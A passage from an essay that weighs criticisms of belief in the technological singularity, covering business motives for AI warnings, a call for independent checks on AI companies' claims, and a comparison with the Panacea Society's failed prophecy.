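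Some critics object that belief in the singularity is good for business. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some executives of warning about AI so that regulation will protect them from competitors. Other critics say that predictions of superintelligence help to attract investment. The predictions could be correct even if both claims are true, but motives do matter when the public has to take a company's word. If a drug company reports that its new medicine works, its financial interest is a good reason to ask for an independent trial, though not to assume that the medicine fails. For the same reason, there should be independent checks on AI companies' reports of how much research their own systems do.

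A better test of whether people hold a belief on faith is how they respond when a prediction fails. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, a religious community in Bedford, England, that began in 1919. Its members believed that the town was the site of the Garden of Eden and that Jesus would return to join them there. The last member died in 2012, after waiting for most of her life. Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Vinge's range of dates for the singularity ends in 2030. If those years pass without the predicted events, people who forecast the singularity should become less confident in it rather than simply choose a later date.
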